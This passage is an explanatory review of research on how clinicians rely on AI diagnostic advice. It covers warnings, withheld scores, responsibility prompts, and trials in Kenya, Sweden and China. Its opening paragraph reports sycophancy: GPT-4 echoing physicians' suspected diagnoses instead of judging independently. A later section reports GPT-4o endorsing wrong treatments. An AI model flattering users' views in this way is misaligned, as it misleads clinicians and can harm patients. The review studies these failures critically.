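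This happened although the researchers had tried to prevent it. *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of the trial, quotes the instruction that GPT-4 should conduct its own analysis before considering the physician's input. But the model's input also included the physician's answers, and language models tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy.

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent. If a physician wrongly suspects a lung infection and tells the chatbot, the chatbot may simply repeat the suggestion in its list, and the physician may take this as confirmation. This is another form of the overlap problem from the chest X-ray experiment, but here the physician's answer creates the overlap. A system could avoid it by sending the model the case alone, storing its analysis, and adding the physician's answer only for the synthesis.

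### Warnings beside the advice

Explanations and second opinions leave clinicians to work out when the advice is wrong, whereas a warning gives them some indication. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a warning with 72 physicians who had training in AI. Each judged six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations.

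Half of the trial's design was a nudge, a cue that steers people without restricting their choices. Physicians in the treatment group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was meant to stop them from expecting perfection. They also saw a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Three language models produced the rating. According to the trial's registry entry, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each generate a confidence score for the recommendation. The light would be red if the average score was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

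Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received both cues, so the difference could be due to the accuracy figure, the traffic light or both. Clinics in Kenya have also tried traffic-light alerts, with real patients.

The average covers all six vignettes, so it could hide lower scores on the three with sound recommendations. If the nudge had no effect on those three, it raised scores on the three with flawed recommendations by about 15 points. A gain of 19 points on the flawed recommendations and a loss of 4 on the sound ones would produce the same average. Half of the trial's recommendations were flawed, so the gain counts for far more in the average than it would with a system that is usually right.

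### When the warning is wrong

A traffic light shown beside a recommendation is also AI advice, and physicians can rely on it too much. It can be red when the recommendation is correct or green when the recommendation is wrong.

False red lights become more common as the underlying advice improves. Suppose, using invented figures, that the light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, 400 of the 450 red lights are justified. If only 5% are wrong, 40 of the 135 red lights are justified, and a physician who obeyed every one would discard 95 correct recommendations to avoid 40 wrong ones.

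The rule for showing a red light makes this more likely. If ChatGPT is usually right 80% of the time, a recommendation with an average confidence of 75% gets a red light. If the rating is accurate, that recommendation is still right three times out of four, so a red light is a good reason to check it but not to reject it outright.

A small loss of trust in right advice can cancel a large gain in resisting wrong advice, because a good system gives physicians many more chances to benefit from its right answers than to resist its wrong ones. In the CORA experiment, physicians kept their own right answer in 31 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. If a warning had raised this to 41, RSR would have risen from 65% to 85%. The ten extra correct decisions would have been cancelled if the same warning had made physicians adopt CORA's right answer in 100 cases instead of 110, a fall in RAIR from 64%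 to 58%.

A missing warning may be more dangerous than a false one. In a 2017 prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed more dangerous prescriptions when the alert system failed to flag them than when they had no alerts. A green light beside a wrong diagnosis could have the same effect, and three models that agree may be more convincing than one.

Planted errors probably make the traffic light look more reliable than it would be in practice. GPT-5.1, one of the three planned raters, has a good chance of detecting a mistake that researchers inserted, but would probably be less likely to detect one that ChatGPT-5.1 produced itself. The other two raters, Claude and Gemini, are trained on much of the same medical text and may make some of the same mistakes. A stricter test would use recommendations that ChatGPT got wrong on its own, and would report physicians' accuracy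 separately for justified and false lights.

### Advice that the system withholds

A system that can predict when its advice is likely to be wrong could hide that advice instead of attaching a warning, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers have mostly evaluated it by simulation. They collect answers from clinicians and an AI separately, then use the clinician's unaided answer wherever the AI would have withheld its advice. The simulation assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld its advice decide just as they would without any AI.

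Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They again studied acute respiratory failure, recruiting 259 clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician judged three cases unaided and then six with an AI that gave a separate score from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. The clinicians also chose treatments (antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD).

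The researchers randomised 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw only some scores, with the rest replaced by a message that the model "defers to you". Because the researchers knew the diagnoses, they could withhold every wrong score. They also withheld a few right ones to mimic the imperfect selection expected in a hospital, so about 89% of the withheld scores were wrong. A real system would have to choose which scores to withhold based on its own uncertainty, and would choose less accurately.

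The results below concern only the conditions whose scores the system withheld from one group and showed to the other:

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without having the condition (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left untreated despite having it (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores removed nearly all of the unnecessary treatment that wrong scores had caused, but clinicians left the condition untreated as often without a score as with a wrong one. If they had behaved as the simulations assume, the last column would match the first.

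The overall fall from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatment was. Jabbour and colleagues had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and they report similar trends for it. The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness could account for some of the decline, but it would not explain why missed treatment rose while unnecessary treatment stayed the same.

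### Why silence can reassure

Clinicians may take the absence of a score to mean the absence of disease. To prevent this, Jabbour and colleagues had everyone in the selective group tick a box before starting to confirm that, when no score appeared, the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Participants could still have forgotten this six cases later, particularly because many hospital devices do stay silent when nothing is wrong.

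The visible scores may also draw attention away from the missing ones. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily. Having found one good explanation for the patient's breathing trouble, the clinician may not look for another. Jabbour and colleagues call this availability bias, the tendency to judge something as more likely when it is easier to recall. It could not arise in the same way in experiments where the AI shows either all of its answer or none of it.

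Clinicians are sometimes right to be reassured when a system withholds its score. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the system withholds its score for 10% of those with pneumonia (30 patients) and 30% of those without it (210 patients). A withheld score then lowers the probability of pneumonia from 30% to 12.5%. If the system withheld scores equally often in both groups, the probability would stay at 30%, and if it withheld them more often for patients with pneumonia, the probability would rise. Clinicians can't tell which case applies unless they know whether the system withholds scores more often for one group, and the phrase "defers to you" doesn't include that information.

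Clinicians who had used a decision support tool before seemed less affected when the system withheld scores. Their false-negative rate rose by 2 percentage points, compared with 13 for those who had not, though the researchers did not test this difference statistically. Experience may have taught them how to interpret a missing score, but they were also older and more often physicians. The rate rose by similar amounts among physicians (11 points) and among nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points).

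How much harm this remedy does depends on which mistake is worse. Jabbour and colleagues argue that for acute respiratory failure it may be undertreatment, since a patient with a severe infection can get worse quickly without antibiotics. For a condition with a risky treatment and little danger in waiting, the same change in errors could be welcome. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the system withheld scores (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they worked without AI (1.17). Jabbour and colleagues suggest more training with the tool, and designers could also try a message that names the condition and says it remains possible, but the experiment tested neither idea.

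### Dividing responsibility between physician and AI

Clinicians may also check advice less carefully if they feel that someone else shares the blame for a mistake. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, varied how responsibility was allocated and kept the rest of the task the same. They randomised 105 physicians on a Chinese research platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96 for analysis. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the physicians diagnosed ten cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination.

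For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. The physician moved on to the next case if the two diagnoses matched, and could revise their answer if they didn't.

Three of the four groups read a statement about responsibility at the start and saw a matching prompt during the cases, while the control group saw neither. Under full responsibility, the physician was accountable for the decision, and under equal responsibility, the physician and the AI's developers shared accountability. Under what Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, a reminder of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed.

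| Group (24 physicians each) | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.04 |

The confidence gap ranges from 0 to 1, and a smaller gap means physicians had a better idea of how often they were right. Dynamic responsibility raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The drop in accuracy under equal responsibility could be due to chance (−19.9 to 0.7), but the wider confidence gap is unlikely to be.

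Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy. They may already assume that they are. The statement also came before the first case, when they had no decision to reconsider. Liu and Wu take the result as evidence against relying on liability alone to keep clinicians vigilant. But an online statement carries no legal consequences, so the trial can't show how doctors respond to a real risk of being sued.

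The results for the equal and dynamic groups are harder to interpret. Both groups revised their diagnoses at similar rates, and more often than the other two groups, but one group's final accuracy was 22 points higher than the other's. Liu and Wu suggest that shared responsibility led physicians to accept the AI's answer with less thought, while the reminder made them check it. But GPT-5.2 would probably get most licensing-examination questions right, so switching to its answers often should raise accuracy even without much thought. The trial counted revisions without separating corrections from new mistakes, and it did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. RAIR and RSR for each group would show whether the reminder helped physicians adopt right advice, resist wrong advice or both.

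The reminder might also have worked for a reason unrelated to responsibility. A message at the moment of disagreement prompts the physician to look again, so "please check this case" might have worked equally well. A fifth group shown that message would have tested this. With 24 physicians per group, the size of the benefit is also uncertain.

The reminders did not seem to burden the physicians, as the dynamic and equal groups both reported a lower mental load than the control group. But ten cases are too few to reveal alert fatigue, and Liu and Wu acknowledge that reminders could lose their effect over time. Also, when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, a reminder triggered by disagreement does not appear, and the AI's agreement may make the physician more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

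## Randomised trials with patients

A better decision does not always make a patient healthier. Someone with a cold will recover even if the doctor wrongly prescribes an antibiotic, and someone with advanced cancer may die despite the right treatment. Researchers therefore distinguish process measures, which describe the care (such as whether the diagnosis was correct), from patient outcomes, or what happened to the patient afterwards. Experiments with images and written cases can only measure process. Two studies of the same tool in Kenya measured both.

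### AI Consult and the first study

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship. When an officer completes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication in Penda's electronic record, a built-in check called AI Consult sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. A green tick means no concerns were flagged. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the officer can open or ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer has to acknowledge but can close without changing the entry.

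Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared the two groups. They report 39,849 visits, although the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool read the records of 5,666 visits and rated each on five-point scales. Either of the two lowest ratings counted as an error.

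The table covers the main study period, which began in March. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
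| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Raters found treatment errors in more than half of visits, but the category includes leaving out advice to the patient or a follow-up plan. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Their agreement on treatment errors was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. Random disagreement of this kind usually makes a real difference between groups harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have produced the reductions.

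A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the patients' records. If an officer asked about allergies but did not write down the answer, the raters could not tell that the officer had asked. Officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes (a median of about 600 characters by the end of the study, against 490), and the tool showed a red alert when vital signs were missing. Some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may therefore be better record-keeping. Language models' ratings of the same kind of record showed a larger fall in treatment errors than the physicians' ratings did (21.5% with GPT-4.1). Korom and colleagues suggest this could be because a language model had also been checking the officers' notes as they wrote them.

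Penda coached officers to act on the alerts during the main period, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. OpenAI funded the study, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the call.

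In two deaths during the study, the software's alerts did not reach an officer or did not change the care. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer without the tool. The software, running silently in the background, had flagged the need for a closer check of the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died although red alerts had recommended oxygen. The officer may never have seen them, because the alerts did not yet display reliably. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable, though that is easier to judge once the outcome is known.

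### The same tool, judged by treatment failure

The second study began four days after the first ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in June 2026, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to use the same record system with AI Consult switched on or off. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice.

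Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, and safety events ranging from a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription to death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events qualified, without knowing whether the officer had used AI. This outcome reflected patients' health much more directly than a rating of the notes would, though not purely, because a missed diagnosis could count as a failure.

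Treatment failed slightly more often in patients with AI Consult (102 of 4,693, or 2.2%) than in those without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because an odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks when an event is rare, this suggests about a quarter fewer failures with AI.

### How adjustment can reverse a result

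This can happen when one group has more patients from clinics where treatment fails more often. In the invented example below, AI reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics, but most of the AI group's patients attend the high-risk one:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk clinic | 72 of 2,400 (3%) | 48 of 1,200 (4%) |
| Low-risk clinic | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 (1%) |
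| Both clinics | 84 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The clinics' patients were unevenly split between the two groups, as this explanation requires. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of those in the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal, so it isn't certain that the clinics caused it. Differences between individual officers could also have caused it. If a few busy officers in the AI group had unusually many failures, the raw count would include all of those failures, whereas the statistical model would attribute some to the officers rather than the tool.

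Neither figure is strong evidence of an effect. With 196 failures in total, the two groups could easily differ by 14 or so by chance, and the observed difference was eight. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure includes both a 45% reduction in the odds and an 8% increase. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult, but these are not separate confirmations, because the model that produced them pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

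### Why rare outcomes need very large trials

The trial was large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Few interventions halve the rate of a bad outcome, and the first study, which found a 12.7% reduction in treatment errors, gave little reason to expect AI Consult to do so. Even if every treatment failure came from such an error, and the tool prevented harmful errors as often as harmless ones, failures would fall only from 2% to about 1.75%.

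A standard formula gives the number of patients needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

Patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the event rates in the two groups. The difference between them is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed. The totals below cover both groups and include the 50% that Agweyu and colleagues added because patients who see the same officer tend to be similar.

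| What the trial would have to detect | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| Treatment errors fall from 57% to 49% | about 1,800 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2% to 1% | about 6,900 |
| Treatment failures fall from 2% to 1.75% | about 139,000 |
| Hospital admissions and deaths fall from 0.4% to 0.3% | about 164,000 |

The trial aimed to recruit 9,000 patients, which included an allowance for 10% being lost to follow-up. After an early safety review, two outside academics estimated that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would require more than 100,000 patients. The organisers decided not to extend the trial.

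The trial also provides limited evidence about safety because few patients died or went into hospital. There were 17 in the control group and 14 in the AI group, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool, AI Consult. The paper's summary calls the tool safe, but its discussion warns that the trial could not detect rare harms.

### Better notes, similar outcomes

The family physicians also rated the records of 2,000 visits, and they rated those from officers with AI Consult higher. The odds ratio was 1.74 for an appropriate diagnosis, 1.68 for a comprehensive note and 1.71 for an appropriate treatment plan, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. A summary for doctors, epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026), overstates the effect by describing officers with the tool as about 70% more likely to record these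 things. If half of the plans had reached a given rating without the tool, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that 63% reached it with the tool.

Outcomes changed so little partly because many of the patients would have recovered anyway. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. When most illnesses clear up by themselves, better reasoning prevents few bad outcomes. Fourteen days is also too short to see the benefit of treating high blood pressure, which might prevent a stroke years later.

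But the officers' treatment may also have changed less than their notes did. Among patients with a fever of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it. The two groups also had similar rates of incorrect malaria prescriptions, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, and referrals of malnourished children to a nutritionist. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Antibiotic costs did fall by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 spent on the language model. Agweyu and colleagues had not planned this cost analysis in advance, and they left out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

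Conditions at Penda may have hidden part of the benefit. The network already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, which left less room for improvement than at many other clinics. Officers in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss patients, and a configuration error briefly gave some control officers access to the tool.

Patient outcomes can also be a misleading measure of good care. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medication sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Patients who expect an antibiotic and don't get one may go to another clinic. A tool that leads officers to prescribe fewer unnecessary drugs could therefore increase the number of patients who seem dissatisfied or unwell.

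### One thousand red alerts

AI advice can help patients only if clinicians act on it. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 (92%). Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel then judged whether each officer's decision to follow or not follow the advice was clinically justified. It was a verdict on the response to the alert, and the officer's treatment of the patient may have been reasonable in other respects. The panel considered 284 responses justified and 716 unjustified. The counts in the paper's flow diagram show which ones:

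| Officer's response | All alerts | Advice safe and appropriate | Advice unsafe or inappropriate | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 9 | 180 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 532 | 16 | 86 |
| Not followed | 232 | 206 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 918 | 42 | 284 |

(The panel rated the advice in the other 40 alerts as neutral.)

In 701 of the 716 unjustified responses, the officer had followed only some or none of the advice, which is strong evidence of under-reliance. Over-reliance was much rarer, mainly because the advice was rarely unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed such advice in nine of 42 alerts (21%), about the same share as for safe advice (20%). They rejected it more often than safe advice (40% compared with 22%), which suggests some ability to tell the two apart, but 42 alerts are too few to be sure.

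These figures are not equivalent to RAIR, because the panel did not record whether the officer's original entry was wrong. Following advice "partly" could also mean many things. If an alert recommended a blood test, a different drug and a return visit, an officer who changed only the drug may have made the most important correction. The panel worked from the records, which may have left out an officer's good reasons for not following the advice, such as that the patient could not afford the test. One officer in the first study complained that injections triggered red alerts even after the officer had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything.

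Still, if even half of the panel's verdicts were right, officers did not act on a lot of useful advice. The trial therefore estimates the benefit of AI Consult as officers used it, and the benefit could be larger if they acted on more of the sound advice or if the tool ran on a better model. GPT-4o was behind OpenAI's best models when the trial took place, and Penda had chosen it for the first study partly because it responded quickly.

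### MASAI and the allocation of radiologists

The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI was more than ten times as large as the Kenyan trial, so it could measure a much rarer outcome. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

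The AI in MASAI gave radiologists ordinary advice by marking suspicious areas, and it also determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that examinations with a low or intermediate risk score went to one radiologist, while those with a high score went to two. About 90% went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That works out at about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer, which is close to the 44% reduction the trial reported.

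Triage can prevent a second radiologist from seeing a cancer they might have spotted, because images with low scores are read only once. The first radiologist can reject a wrong mark but cannot make up for the missing second reading. The trial compared triage and marks together with standard reading, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from the extra attention to high-risk images.

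Other screening programmes have used AI without letting it influence the radiologists' first judgement. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had selected it. This prevents automation bias during the initial reading, but it doesn't reduce the number of readings radiologists have to do.

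### Cancers found and cancers missed

MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram and others grew afterwards. Their rate tends to be a better guide to the value of screening than the number of cancers found, because finding more cancers helps only if treating them earlier makes a difference.

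| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The detection rates come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that one reader with AI is not much worse than two without it for most women, but it does not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

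Sensitivity, which did improve significantly, combines the two rows of the table, because interval cancers count as missed:

With AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

Without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74%

Most of this improvement comes from the first row. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers but led to only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women. If every extra cancer would otherwise have appeared between screenings, the two numbers would be about equal. Some of the other cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they grew too slowly to ever harm the woman and did not need treatment. Chance may also account for part of the gap.

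The position paper takes a favourable view because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Screening is meant to catch such cancers, but some can grow slowly, so overdiagnosis cannot be ruled out. The interval cancers are also somewhat encouraging, as the AI group had fewer invasive ones (75, compared with 89) and fewer that had grown beyond two centimetres or spread into nearby tissue (38, compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues report these differences descriptively and do not claim that they are statistically reliable. Comparing deaths from breast cancer would take many more years and probably many more women.

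### EyeFM and retinal screening

A smaller trial in China reported a much larger improvement in accuracy. It tested EyeFM, a system trained on 14.5 million images that interprets several kinds of eye image together with text. CGTN (2025) reports that the trial randomised 16 ophthalmologists at one centre to use EyeFM or provide standard care alone while screening 668 high-risk patients for retinal disease. *AI Foundation Model Improves Ophthalmologist Diagnostic Accuracy in Randomized Controlled Trial*, an online summary by jameslk, states that ophthalmologists with EyeFM made the correct diagnosis for 92.2% of patients and the correct referral for 92.2%, compared with 75.4% and 80.5% for those without it.

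The small number of ophthalmologists is the main reason for caution. Each saw about 42 patients on average. With an assumed correlation of 0.05 between patients of the same doctor, the 668 patients would provide about as much information as 220 independent ones. A gap of 17 percentage points is large enough to be distinguishable from chance even with 220 patients, but its exact size is uncertain. Two or three unusually skilled ophthalmologists in one group could have shifted the result by several points.

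Patients in the EyeFM group also followed advice about further care more often. A correct referral helps only patients who attend, so adherence is closer to a health outcome than diagnostic accuracy is, but it does not show that EyeFM preserved anyone's sight.

### Certified software that saved time

Regulatory approval does not guarantee an improvement in accuracy. The 2026 ALLIANCE trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language-model system that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, although the trial used written rheumatology cases instead of patients. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), researchers randomised 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries. Each physician gave a diagnosis, consulted either Prof. Valmed or conventional search tools, and then gave a second diagnosis.

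| | Correct first-choice diagnosis before | Correct first-choice diagnosis after | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prof. Valmed | 22.2% | 33.3% | 94 seconds |
| Conventional tools | 23.3% | 35.0% | 206 seconds |

The software had no apparent advantage in accuracy. The share of correct diagnoses rose by 11 points among physicians who used it and by nearly 12 points among those who looked things up in the usual way.

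ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that Prof. Valmed alone was also right in 33.3% of cases, so poor use of its advice may not be the main reason for the result. Physicians could have done better only by recognising when the tool was wrong. The equal percentages don't show that physicians copied its answers, since the physicians and the tool may have been right about different cases.

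Yesil Science concludes that such tools speed up confident mistakes, and says the researchers raised concerns about overconfidence and over-reliance. That conclusion undervalues the time saved. If accuracy is the same, saving nearly two minutes per case is a benefit, because a doctor could spend that time examining the patient. However, the trial does not prove that accuracy is the same, because a study of this size could miss a modest loss. The paper had not been peer reviewed when RheumNow reported on it.

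## Observation of tools in routine use

Researchers can study how clinicians use a tool in routine care by examining the system's logs and interviewing its users. These sources can show how many clinicians open the tool, when in a visit they open it, and whether they still use it after several months. A trial estimates the average effect of giving clinicians a tool, but often reveals less about these patterns of use. In routine care, however, clinicians choose when to use the tool, so the patients they treat with it may differ from other patients.

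### How AI Consult spread through Penda's clinics

The version of AI Consult in the Kenyan trials checked records automatically. An earlier version, which Penda Health introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed 258,106 visits to Penda's 16 clinics over the following eight months and collected the views of 42 staff. Use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits.

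After pressing the button, the clinician chose one of four prompts, which went to OpenAI's GPT-4 with the patient's record. The comprehensive prompt produced several paragraphs of advice. Early users found this too long, so Penda added a summary of at most one paragraph. Clinicians chose the summary for 61% of their 75,519 requests and the comprehensive version for 15%.

Most clinicians used the tool in the consulting room, often after taking the patient's history and sometimes again when test results came back. If a case looked familiar, they might not open it. This saves time, but a clinician who mistakes a serious illness for a routine one has no reason to ask for help. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that clinicians used the button to request advice in only about half of visits, either because they had no time to read the advice or because they thought they didn't need it. Penda then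 made the tool run in the background.

Seven of the staff recalled early scepticism or fear that the tool would replace them. Training and support from colleagues helped to change their minds. Staff still complained about slow internet connections and about advice to use drugs that Kenyan clinics could not get. Nine thought the tool could lengthen a visit, while 13 said it saved them time looking for a colleague to consult. Consulting the tool instead of a colleague may have a drawback, since a language model can't examine the patient as a colleague can.

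User ratings are weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Clinicians rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive, but their opinion of the rest is unknown. One clinician also credited the tool with improving patient satisfaction. The clinics' satisfaction score rose from a three-month average of about 74 to 77, but it did not consistently rise with use of the tool. Between May and June, requests to the tool increased by more than 70% while the score fell from 78 to 70.

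### What changed after clinicians read the advice

Clinicians can request a tool's advice and still not act on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had requested the comprehensive advice, which by then came from GPT-4o. The panel compared the notes from before and after each request and found that the advice led to no change in 62% of visits. Some of those notes needed no change, since the panel had no safety concerns about 63% of the original notes.

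Use also varied widely between clinics whose clinicians had the same software and employer. In September, they opened the tool in 80.6% of visits at the Kangemi clinic and 40.7% at Umoja 2.

The most worrying result is that clinicians followed potentially harmful advice more often than beneficial advice. GPT-4o made potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and clinicians followed them at least partly in 67 (58%). They followed only 22% of the beneficial advice. In 362 visits, they continued with their own potentially harmful plan even though GPT-4o had offered helpful guidance.

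Clinicians probably seem to prefer bad advice to good in these percentages because acting on beneficial advice meant changing the notes, while they could sometimes "follow" harmful advice without changing anything. Agweyu and colleagues re-examined the cases flagged as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. In such cases, a clinician who never read the answer could appear to have followed it. In the later randomised trial of AI Consult, officers fully followed unsafe advice about as often as safe advice.

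The review also had no comparison group, and clinicians may have opened the tool for harder cases. Some would have changed their notes without it. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the advice, though judgements of potential harm were uncertain. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns.

### An emergency department where use declined

Doctors' use of SHAKED, an emergency department tool built on several language models, fell from 68% to 30% during a 2026 study published in *Nature Medicine*. Researchers followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units, only one of which had the tool. Yesil (2026) summarises the study in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*.

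Use also declined within shifts. Each additional hour at work reduced the odds of a doctor opening the tool by 28% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). If a doctor opened it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, that rate would imply 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. (The 60% is an assumption for illustration.)

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but hours on shift do not directly measure tiredness. The department may have been busier later in the shift, or doctors may have had fewer new decisions to make about patients they already knew. The decline over four weeks needs a further explanation, because shifts do not get longer each week. Doctors may have tried the tool out of curiosity and then decided when it was worth the effort. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were selective.

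Poor advice is an unlikely explanation, since expert reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. Patients nevertheless stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. The low use makes this result hard to interpret. If SHAKED saved 20 minutes whenever doctors opened it, and they opened it for half of their patients, the average stay would be only 10 minutes shorter. Comparing only the patients for whom doctors opened it would not solve this problem, because doctors chose which patients to use it for.

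Timing may partly explain the contrast with Penda. Penda's clinicians started with very low use, but they had eight months of experience and repeated training. Use of SHAKED started high, and four weeks is too short to know where it would have settled.

### Advice that clinicians reject

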